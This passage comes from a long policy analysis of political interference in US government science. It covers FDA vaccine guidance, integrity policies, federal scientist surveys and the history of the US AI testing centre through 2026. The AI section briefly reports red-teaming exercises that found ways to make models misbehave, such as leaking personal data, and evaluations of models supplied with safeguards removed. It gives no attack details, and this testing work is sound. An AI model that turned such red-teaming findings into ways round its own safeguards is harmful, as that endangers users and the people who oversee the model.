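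The White House probably approved the guidance because the FDA had already published the criteria. It had refused for two weeks, then gave in within hours of publication. An official told The Washington Post that the approval came shortly after the FDA posted the criteria, and Trump's tweet does not suggest that he had changed his mind.

Press coverage is a better alternative explanation, because the *Times* report had made the block a public embarrassment before the FDA acted. But newspapers had been reporting on the two-month plan since September, according to RAPS, and Trump had attacked it on television without giving way. Coverage probably made the block more politically damaging, but it was publication that removed the benefit of keeping it.

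The effect of the committee papers is harder to separate from that of Hahn's own resolve. The plasma affair had damaged his reputation only six weeks earlier, and he had good reason not to repeat it. The FDA had no advisory meeting scheduled on plasma, so he had no similar way to publish the evidence before a decision. His resolve and his means of publishing evidence both changed between August and October, and either might have failed without the other.

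Publishing the guidance probably did not change the date of the first vaccine by much. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November, after the election, and applied on 20 November. More importantly, publication let outsiders check whether the FDA kept to its standard. At its October meeting, the advisory committee broadly agreed that the data should not fall below the standard in the guidance, according to FDA slides (2020). Some members thought two months was too short, which was the opposite of the White House's objection.

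The FDA came under pressure again in December. The committee met on Pfizer's vaccine on the 10th, and Hahn told Meadows that evening that the FDA would authorise it. The next day Meadows reportedly told Hahn to resign if the agency did not authorise the vaccine by nightfall. The FDA authorised it that day. Because the agency had already decided to do so, the threat could have sped up the paperwork but is unlikely to have affected the scientific judgement. Hahn later told the House panel that Congress should seriously consider making the FDA independent of the health department.

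### Guidance removed from the website

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to remove material that promoted what the order called "gender ideology". The Office of Personnel Management gave them until the end of the month to comply. Health agencies took down many pages, including two draft FDA guidance documents. One explained how to study whether medicines and medical devices affect men and women differently. The other dealt with plans to recruit a wider range of people for clinical trials, which Congress had required in 2022.

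Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued. The government argued that it could decide what to publish on its own websites and that copies of the pages remained in an internet archive. The doctors replied that they used the information to treat patients and design research. On 11 February Judge John Bates ordered the health agencies to restore the pages while the case continued. He found that they had probably broken the law by giving no notice or proper explanation when they removed information that people relied on. In July he ruled largely in the doctors' favour.

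Taking down the draft guidance on differences between men and women under a general order about gender was political editing, because the draft was mainly about how to analyse data and nobody had offered evidence that its methods were wrong. A new government can withdraw guidance it dislikes, though, and rules on recruiting for trials do involve policy choices.

The court's remedy came faster than in the Plan B dispute, but it was limited. The department put a notice on the restored pages saying that the administration rejected them. The order also could not make the FDA finish the drafts or use them when assessing applications.

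### New leaders and new vaccine rules

Marks, one of the officials who had got the vaccine criteria published in 2020, resigned under pressure in March 2025. In his resignation letter he accused the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, of wanting misinformation confirmed. The department replied that Marks had no place at the FDA if he did not support restoring scientific standards and transparency.

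In April Sara Brenner, then the FDA's second-in-command, told vaccine officials to delay a decision on Novavax's Covid vaccine. The agency approved it the next month with restrictions and follow-up requirements it had not previously imposed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Marty Makary, the commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks, then announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA would readily approve Covid vaccines for people over 64 and others at high risk, but would expect new randomised trials before approving them for healthy younger adults. They argued that the benefit of repeated doses for healthy people was uncertain and that other rich countries already had narrower recommendations.

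Asking for stronger trials is a defensible policy, and Makary and Prasad explained it under their own names. Critics objected that new placebo trials would take too long for a vaccine that changes every year, and that the FDA had not consulted its advisory committee first. The second objection seems stronger, because a public meeting would have shown whether outside experts agreed and given the FDA's own reviewers a place to present the data.

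Kennedy also changed advisory bodies outside the FDA. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccine use, saying that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust. Medical societies replied that members already had to declare their interests and that his replacements included people known for criticising vaccines. A federal court later blocked Kennedy's attempts to change vaccine policy, according to a headline in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he was seeking new members for a separate committee that had not met since 2024. The same week, Trump signed an order calling for children to get their vaccinations at separate visits.

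The FDA's vaccine committee still gave advice that the agency's leaders might not have expected. In June 2026 it voted 9 to 0 to recommend Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for adults aged 50 and over, its first recommendation of a vaccine since 2023 (Kim, 2026, *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023*). The FDA had earlier refused to accept the application for review (Kansteiner, 2026, *Amenable FDA review bodes well for Moderna's mRNA flu shot*). The vote shows that the committee could still reach an independent view, but the agency's leaders decide when to consult it.

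By then Makary and Prasad had left. Makary resigned in May 2026 after scientific disputes, dismissals and leaks about disorder at the agency. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run its food programme, took over temporarily. Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a White House policy aide, as permanent commissioner. When senators questioned her about vaccines in September, she said she would "follow the law" on key decisions (Gardner, 2026, *FDA nominee Overton parries vaccine questions at Senate hearing*). Trump withdrew the nomination in November as Republican support weakened.

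On 30 November Kennedy named Brenner acting commissioner. Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Kennedy said Brenner had regulatory expertise and the respect of career staff. Her critics point to the Novavax delay and her part in a programme that gave faster reviews to drugs the administration favoured. Democrats in Congress and outside lawyers have questioned whether that programme met the FDA's scientific standards.

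*Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term. Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, and acting heads can usually serve for only 210 days, so the agency may have several acting commissioners in a row. An acting commissioner who had been Kennedy's adviser until the week of the appointment would probably find it harder than Hahn did to publish something the administration wanted to hold back. Even Hahn, whom the Senate had confirmed, told the House panel that he had not been sure he could refuse the White House's choice of press officer.

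## Rules meant to protect government science, and evidence on whether they work

When the White House held back the FDA's vaccine guidance in 2020, the agency already had a written policy that included protecting its scientists from political influence as a key principle. The FDA has no record of any formal complaint under that policy. Since 2009, American presidents have issued several sets of general rules for government science, which were meant to protect findings without relying on the courage of each agency's head.

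### The scientific integrity policies

The policies grew out of protests against President George W. Bush's administration, including a 2004 statement signed by thousands of scientists. In March 2009 President Obama issued a memorandum stating that political officials should not suppress or alter scientific findings, and that each agency should have procedures for dealing with breaches. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy added guidance in 2010 on talking to the press, choosing outside advisers and letting staff publish.

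Each agency then wrote and enforced its own policy. Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*, counted 28 federal bodies with such policies and found that the contents varied widely. Some policies let scientists submit work to outside journals or gave them the last review of agency statements that referred to their work.

President Biden went further in a January 2021 memorandum, telling agencies to appoint scientific integrity officers, train their staff, and publish a procedure for reporting, investigating and appealing alleged violations. In January 2022, an interagency task force defined political interference as inappropriate, scientifically unjustified intervention in science by political officials or for political reasons. It said violations should have consequences comparable to those for breaches of government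 ethics. The government followed this with a framework for assessing and improving agencies' policies.

### Twelve years without a complaint

In *Scientific Integrity* (2022), the Government Accountability Office examined how the older policies worked at four health agencies. It found that none had defined political interference or explained how to report it. The agencies identified no formal internal allegations of such interference from 2010 through 2021, a period that included the health secretary's order on Plan B and the delay of the vaccine guidance.

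GAO interviewed 16 employees at the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and opened a confidential hotline. Some employees described what they saw as interference but had not reported it because they feared retaliation, didn't know how to report it, or assumed their leaders already knew. A few at the CDC and FDA believed the interference had led to altered or suppressed findings. NIH officials said they had no procedure for interference because NIH had experienced none, although one NIH employee told GAO about a possible instance.

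GAO did not verify these accounts, and there were too few interviews to establish how common interference was. The interviews do show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that there was no interference. Internal complaints are also of limited use when the pressure comes from above the agency. In 2020, an FDA scientist could have told the commissioner that the White House was blocking the guidance, but the White House was pressing the commissioner himself.

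The health department accepted GAO's recommendations. The FDA adopted a definition and a reporting procedure in December 2023, and the CDC, NIH and the department itself revised their policies in autumn 2024. The department launched an optional training course in January 2025, but by March only 120 FDA employees had taken it, according to GAO. For comparison, the organisers of a 2018 survey had listed more than 9,000 FDA staff likely to do scientific work.

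### The 2025 order and who judges disputes

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that reversed much of this. It restored the integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, except where the law required otherwise, until agencies wrote new ones. It also required agencies to reconsider policies from the Biden years, which include all the revisions that followed GAO's report.

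Many of the order's scientific requirements are sensible. Agencies must acknowledge uncertainty, consider dissenting views, and publish the data and models behind influential findings as far as practicable. The free-market think tank CEI, in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, welcomed the order as an answer to the many published results that other scientists cannot reproduce. The order also accuses the CDC of accepting a teachers' union's edits to its guidance on reopening schools. Accepting those edits for reasons other than the evidence would also have been political editing.

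The order's enforcement provisions are much harder to defend. Each agency head chooses a "senior appointee", either a presidential appointee or a non-career senior executive, to oversee how alleged violations are handled. The process can lead to corrections of scientific information, and the appointee can refer employees for discipline. Unless another law applies, this process is the "sole and exclusive" way to deal with an alleged violation. The appointee may consult scientific experts when setting up the process but does not have to consult them about a particular case. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

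FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the order contained nothing about preventing political interference before agencies release findings. The order does prohibit falsification, which includes changing or omitting results in a way that misrepresents the research. That could cover an official who rewrites a measurement, but probably not one who delays an accurate report until it no longer matters. In either case, another political appointee would oversee the complaint.

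The Commerce Department has since dropped its policy's warnings about political interference, but it is harder to say how far conduct has changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, counted 562 "attacks on science" between 20 January 2025 and 6 March 2026 in *One Year in, the Anti-Science Agenda of the Trump Administration Is Evident* (2026). It had counted 206 in Trump's whole first term, 19 under Obama and 98 under Bush. The group's *Attacks on Science Tracker Methodology* (2026) defines these as instances of political interference in federal science, but the count also includes repeals of science-based rules, such as the attempt to end the endangerment finding for greenhouse gases. The total therefore mixes policy changes with altered findings and cannot measure political editing alone, and it starts four months before the order.

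### The power to dismiss and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has sometimes protected officials more firmly by limiting the President's power to dismiss them. These laws usually allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so the President could not dismiss an official merely for disagreeing over policy. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Dozens of other agencies run by boards or commissions have similar provisions.

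On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Trump had dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming the cause the law required. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. In the majority's view, the FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution says nothing specific about dismissal, and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. The same day, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history.

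NIST and the FDA never had this protection, so the ruling did not weaken their leaders' job security. Each agency has a single head inside a cabinet department, and Congress never required the President to have a particular reason for dismissing either head.

But the ruling limits what Congress can do for them now. Congress could still take the FDA out of the health department, a step former commissioner Stephen Hahn suggested it consider. Even then, it probably could not stop the President from dismissing the commissioner, because the FDA issues binding rules and decides which medicines companies may sell.

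The Supreme Court's expansion of the president's dismissal powers might not apply to a body that only measures things. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* also quotes him as writing that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A laboratory that reported to Congress and regulated nobody might fit that description, though the Court did not decide this.

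Congress also keeps its power over procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. NIST and the FDA are not run by commissions, but Congress could set deadlines for publishing their technical findings. The President could still dismiss the agency's head, but suppressing the findings would be harder.

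The justices did not decide whether the President can directly dismiss officials appointed by agency heads. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect job protection for ordinary civil servants. At a laboratory like NIST, this could matter more than the director's position, because career scientists take the measurements.

### What federal scientists report

The Union of Concerned Scientists has surveyed federal scientists since 2005. *A Survey of Federal Scientists* (Larson and Connor, 2018) describes the largest of these surveys, which Larson and Connor ran at Iowa State University for the group. They emailed 63,248 people at 16 agencies and received 4,211 usable replies. The response rate was 6.67% overall, 3.77% at the FDA and 3.02% at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

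The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) reports a similar survey from autumn 2022, which went to 46,616 people at six agencies. It drew 1,828 replies, a response rate of 3.92% overall and 2.11% at the FDA. Neither survey included NIST.

In 2018, half of survey respondents agreed that political interests hindered science-based decisions at their agency, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. In 2022, 35% agreed, though that figure covers fewer agencies. Seventy-nine percent of the 2022 respondents said their agency followed its integrity policy, but requests to leave politically contentious words out of scientific work had not clearly become less common. The table shows the share of respondents who reported such a request.

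| Agency | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | 30% | 36% |
| EPA | 37% | 31% |
| FDA | 14% | 25% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 29% | 25% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 16% | 21% |
| Department of Agriculture | 23% | 15% |

The low response rates make all these figures unreliable. The 14% at the FDA in 2018, for example, represents 47 respondents, while the organisers considered 9,378 people eligible. The true figure would be 0.5% if none of the people who did not answer had received such a request, and about 97% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey data are too limited to show where the true figure lies between them.

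People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer the survey, and people who feared for their jobs less willing. Carter (2018), in *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists*, reported that senior managers at the Fish and Wildlife Service and some EPA offices had discouraged staff from taking part. The organisers also lacked job titles for EPA staff, so they wrote to many people there who may not have been scientists. Carter, who worked on the survey, pointed to research in which response rates of 25% and 50% gave similar results. That offers little reassurance about the FDA, where only about 4% of the staff contacted completed the survey. Earlier surveys had higher response rates. In 2007, almost 1,600 of nearly 5,500 EPA scientists replied, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Surveys of Scientists at Federal Agencies*.

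Comparing agencies within one year is somewhat safer, because all the scientists were surveyed under the same President. In the 2018 data, Goldman and colleagues found that scientists at the EPA and the Interior Department perceived greater losses of integrity than those at the CDC, the FDA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, who thought better of their leaders. All of these agencies had integrity policies. This suggests that a policy does not make up for leaders who oppose an agency's work, though different kinds of people may have replied at each agency.

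### Does legal independence predict actual independence?

Political scientists have compared many regulators to try to find out whether such rules work. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) studied 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. The agencies regulated competition, financial markets, energy, telecoms, medicines, food safety and the environment.

They measured legal independence by scoring each agency's statute on 22 items, such as the length of the head's term, the permitted grounds for dismissal and who controls the budget. Their earlier paper, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, used data on 175 agencies worldwide to work out how much each item reveals about a statute's overall independence. It found that whether the head may hold another government post reveals a lot, while the source of the agency's money reveals very little. The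 resulting scores ran from 0 to 0.99.

Actual independence is much harder to observe, so they used the careers of 321 agency heads as a substitute. They calculated two figures for each agency:

- turnover: 1 divided by the average number of years a head served
- vulnerability: the share of changes of government that a change of head followed within six months

They converted each figure into standard deviations above or below the average for all agencies and combined them:

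actual independence = 1 − (turnover + vulnerability) ÷ 2

Suppose an agency's heads served five years on average, and a head left soon after one of five changes of government. The agency's turnover and vulnerability are then both 0.20. Its turnover is 0.08 standard deviations above average and its vulnerability is 0.79 above average, so it scores 0.57. The average agency scores 1.

Legal independence predicted actual independence, but only modestly. A legal independence score one standard deviation higher went with an actual independence score about 0.2 higher, after allowing for the country's rule of law, its size and the number of parties whose agreement a government needed to act. The rule of law had by far the largest effect. Going from no legal protection to the strongest statute in the sample would have raised actual independence by only about half the gap between the Greek financial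 regulator and its German counterpart.

The result also depends on those statistical adjustments. Without them, the correlation between legal and actual independence was close to zero (0.03). One possible explanation is that countries where politicians are more likely to meddle also write stronger protections, which would hide a real benefit. When Hanretty and Koop counted changes of agency head within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, the effect of legal independence narrowly missed statistical significance.

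Other researchers disagree about how much the law affects independence. Hanretty and Koop cite several studies that found a link, but also Martino Maggetti's study of regulators in ten countries, which found that an agency's age and its membership of European networks mattered more than the law. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a review of this research, concludes that statutes influence an agency's independence but do not fully determine it.

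A more basic problem is that job tenure is weak evidence of what happens to findings. The Bureau of Standards would look independent on this measure in 1953, because its director was still in office six months after the government changed in January. But during those months the Commerce Department had impounded the Bureau's circular on battery additives. The measure would also count against the FDA, even when its scientists had published what they believed, because its commissioners usually change with the President.

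Hanretty and Koop considered whether heads of regulators might keep their jobs by being obedient. They found only 26 who had served for 12 years or more, and little sign that these had been subservient. That is reassuring about the heads, but it does not show whether anyone altered a report. The study is also limited to European regulators with legal powers over companies, which are quite different from an American laboratory or a voluntary standards body.

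### Reputation as protection

If statutes explain so little, an agency's independence may come from its reputation and supporters. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied US agencies of the early twentieth century. As Hanretty and Koop summarise his argument, agencies became independent in practice by building a reputation among broad and diverse networks of supporters. Politicians then left them alone because interfering would have offended too many people, including some of their own allies.

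The variety of an agency's supporters matters because an agency that only one industry values can't easily defy that industry, and politicians can dismiss its defenders as self-interested. The Bureau of Standards was in a stronger position in 1953, when physicists, newspapers and the people in charge of guided missiles all had different reasons to object to the director's dismissal. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the conservative think tank AEI, makes the related argument that if business regulators become less independent in practice, policymakers should worry less about labels and more about credibility.

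Carpenter's theory explains why bodies with weak legal protection sometimes resist pressure. But it is hard to test, because people tend to recognise an agency's strong reputation after it has won. Maggetti's finding about older agencies fits the theory, since these agencies have had longer to build a reputation. Hanretty and Koop found no effect of age, although they said their data did not allow a proper test.

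Reputation protects only what the public can see. When the director of the Bureau of Standards lost his job, the bureau's supporters noticed and got him reinstated. Few outsiders followed what happened to the battery circular, which stayed in an attic. A good reputation can also help spread a bad result. Companies trusted the standard containing Dual EC because it came from NIST, and most had no practical way to judge the NSA's constants themselves. Reputation is most useful when an agency publishes its methods and reasons, so that outsiders can notice a change.

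### Dependence on industry

A body that escapes political control may come to depend on the companies it deals with. They supply much of its information and sometimes its money, and they remain when governments change. Maggetti suggested that ties to industry might strengthen an agency against politicians, because "an agency cannot be a servant of two masters". Hanretty and Koop tested this indirectly by asking whether regulators were more independent of politicians in countries where business and government work closely together. They found no significant effect overall, but they measured each country's economy, not the ties between an agency and its industry, so the concern about dependence on companies remains.

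Their legal index also rates a regulator as more independent if it is funded by fees from the industry it regulates than if it is funded by government grants. This makes sense if politicians are the only threat, and the item has little weight in the total. But on that item alone, the index would rate the European testing services that carmakers choose and pay as more independent than a taxpayer-funded laboratory.

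The FDA relies partly on company fees. In the 2010, 2015, 2018 and 2022 surveys, between 21% and 26% of FDA respondents reported inappropriate influence from senior decision-makers with conflicts of interest, such as a background in a regulated industry. At the other agencies, such reports fell between 2018 and 2022. The same warnings about response rates apply, but the FDA's share changed little under three Presidents with very different attitudes to government science. Rules that only keep politicians away from the agency's findings are unlikely to change that share.

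## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US government's AI testing centre is part of NIST. Congress has defined the jobs of NIST and the FDA in law, but the centre has no statute of its own, so the Commerce Secretary can rename it, change its tasks or replace its director without asking Congress. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

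### Voluntary tests on a small budget

The centre tests advanced AI models mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. NIST's mission statement for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as examples. The centre also looks for security flaws, hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence in models from rival countries.

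No law requires a company to submit a model for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in August 2024. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This helps evaluators measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a taskforce that includes the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the NSA, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes.

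The centre also writes guidance on how to test. In early 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, sets of tasks that a computer can mark. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledged that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. A later draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone trying to do a task.

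The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted about $15 million for 2026 because it included half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

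The difference in resources may have affected the results. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American centre. However, companies decide what to put in those documents, and the centre may have reported problems privately.

### A disputed appointment and an unpublished report

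In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a senior post at the institute. Christiano had helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback and had warned publicly that AI might kill most people. The employees reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a threat to human survival, would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also complained that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was rushing the appointment through. Raimondo made Christiano head of AI safety in April.

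The pressure came through appointments, and the employees' stronger complaint was about procedure. They gave no example of a biased result, and the institute had not yet tested a model, but a normal selection process would have let other scientists compare Christiano with rival candidates. Transformer later named him as an example of the centre's technical talent, which it said was widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington.

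Publishing was already difficult before the administration changed. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, held a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Teams attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. The participants followed NIST's guidance on generative AI and found some of its risk categories too vague to use.

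NIST wrote a report on the exercise but did not publish it. According to Wired in August 2025, the report was one of several AI documents that NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. A person who had worked at NIST told the magazine that publishing papers had become very difficult even under President Biden.

If that account is right, this was political editing through publication clearance, although apparently nobody in the new administration had to order it. Wired's sources were anonymous, and the difficulties under Biden may have been partly ordinary bureaucratic delay. Either way, companies were using guidance that the exercise had shown to be inadequate, and they could not learn from the results.

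### New instructions and two new names

By February 2025 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced that she was leaving, and NIST's director had left to run ANSI, the American member of ISO. Fortune (2025) reported that this left both the institute and NIST without a permanent head while employees feared large staff cuts.

The new administration then changed the institute's remit. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent revised research agreements to the institute's partners, which included universities and companies. The revised agreements removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". They also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from.

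Most of this was policy, because an administration may choose which research to fund. But fairness research includes measuring whether a system makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. When NIST tested face recognition programs in 2019, it found that many produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. These are differences in accuracy, and researchers will miss them if they stop testing for them.

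Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, saying that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing for dangerous abilities but also took on the job of promoting American industry. Its stated mission includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. In March 2026 its chief of staff presented five priorities to NIST's visiting committee, including spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American systems (NIST, 2026).

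These tasks can conflict with testing. If the centre finds a serious flaw in an American model, publishing it may help users but hurt the exports that the centre is supposed to support. NIST had a similar conflict in the 1990s when it endorsed the Clipper chip, although in that case exporters sided with the critics.

The centre's latest name probably comes from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and not to acknowledge the old term (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The new wording does not alter any measurement, but it makes technical documents harder to read. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but the centre's new draft on "SI-Driven Uplift" uses "SI" for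 AI in general.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before the centre existed. The framework is separate from the centre's tests and advises any organisation that builds or uses AI on how to look for and reduce risks. It divides this work into four functions: assigning responsibility for risks (govern), working out where and how a system will be used (map), testing it (measure) and deciding what to do about the results (manage). It also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. A companion document from July 2024 applies this advice to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

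In its published AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework contains little about misinformation or climate change, so much of the affected material is probably in the companion document.

Each subject combines things that a laboratory can measure with choices that it cannot make.

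| Subject | What can be measured | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | How often a model states falsehoods or makes convincing fakes when asked | Who decides disputed claims, and whether a company should refuse such requests |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Whether error rates differ between groups of people | Whom a company should hire, and how large a difference is acceptable |
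| Climate change | How much energy a model uses and what emissions result | Whether those emissions should count against building it |

The framework's advice to prioritise workforce diversity is mostly a recommendation about values, which a new government can fairly withdraw. But the passages on energy use and false content are about what organisations should measure, and the Action Plan offered no evidence that the measurements were faulty. Removing these passages would be political editing, though mild, because the framework is voluntary and companies could still take the measurements.

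The Action Plan was also inconsistent about misinformation. It told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, according to Khanna (2026), a letter from a Democratic congressman. Testing for government propaganda requires much the same methods as testing for other falsehoods.

NIST's list of AI news on 5 December 2026 did not include a revised framework. The revision therefore appears to be pending, and organisations can keep using the 2023 text.

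### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The government had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

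The department gave a milder account. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. Sources told Mitchell that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall.

Burns's appointment raised a reasonable question about conflicts of interest, since he would have overseen tests of his former employers' models and those of their competitors. Governments usually handle such conflicts by requiring officials to sell their shares or recuse themselves from certain decisions, and the department knew his employment history before it hired him. The White House's dispute with Anthropic is not evidence that Burns would have tested the company's models badly. His removal showed other candidates that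 they might lose the job because of a past employer.

Fall had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent director.

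Neither Burns nor Fall had a legal claim to stay, and Burns had no time in four days to win the kind of defenders who had saved Astin's job in 1953.

### The halt to public reports

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Six days later the announcement had disappeared from its website (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The department gave no reason for the deletion, and the link later led to the centre's own site. The agreements were already in the news, so the deletion concealed little, but it was an early sign that officials disagreed about how visible the centre should be.

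A more serious restriction followed. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the article named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause directly and said many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

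The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. Under the order, the government asks companies for voluntary access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified process for measuring what those models can do in cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. CISA, one of the agencies given that work, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research group.

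Security can justify some of this secrecy, but a general pause also covers results that would help nobody attack anything. An account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, especially before anyone has repaired the weakness. Criminals could use even a bare score to choose a model. Software researchers have handled similar risks for decades by warning the maker first, publishing after a repair and leaving out the most dangerous details. The centre could have published a model's overall rating, the method and the uncertainty without any attack instructions.

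The first objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. On 26 June he wrote to the White House, asking it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA but argued that open results helped other researchers and the companies that used AI.

In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September the changes of director, the deleted announcement and the block on assessment reports. As a minority member, he could not force the department to answer. Both letters relied on press reports, so they do not independently confirm that the White House gave the order.

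By then the administration had also finished the rules for its voluntary testing programme. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it showed the rules to participating companies but did not plan to release them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they were still unpublished in September. There is a case for keeping test questions secret, because a developer who knows them can train a model to answer them. It is harder to justify withholding the general procedure or the confidentiality terms that companies accept.

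The halt was only partial. The centre published a 21-page assessment of a Chinese model in July and a joint report with the British institute later that month, and has since issued guidance on evaluation methods and preparing for incidents. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which seems roughly right for assessments of particular models after July but too broad for its work as a whole.

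### Tests of Chinese models

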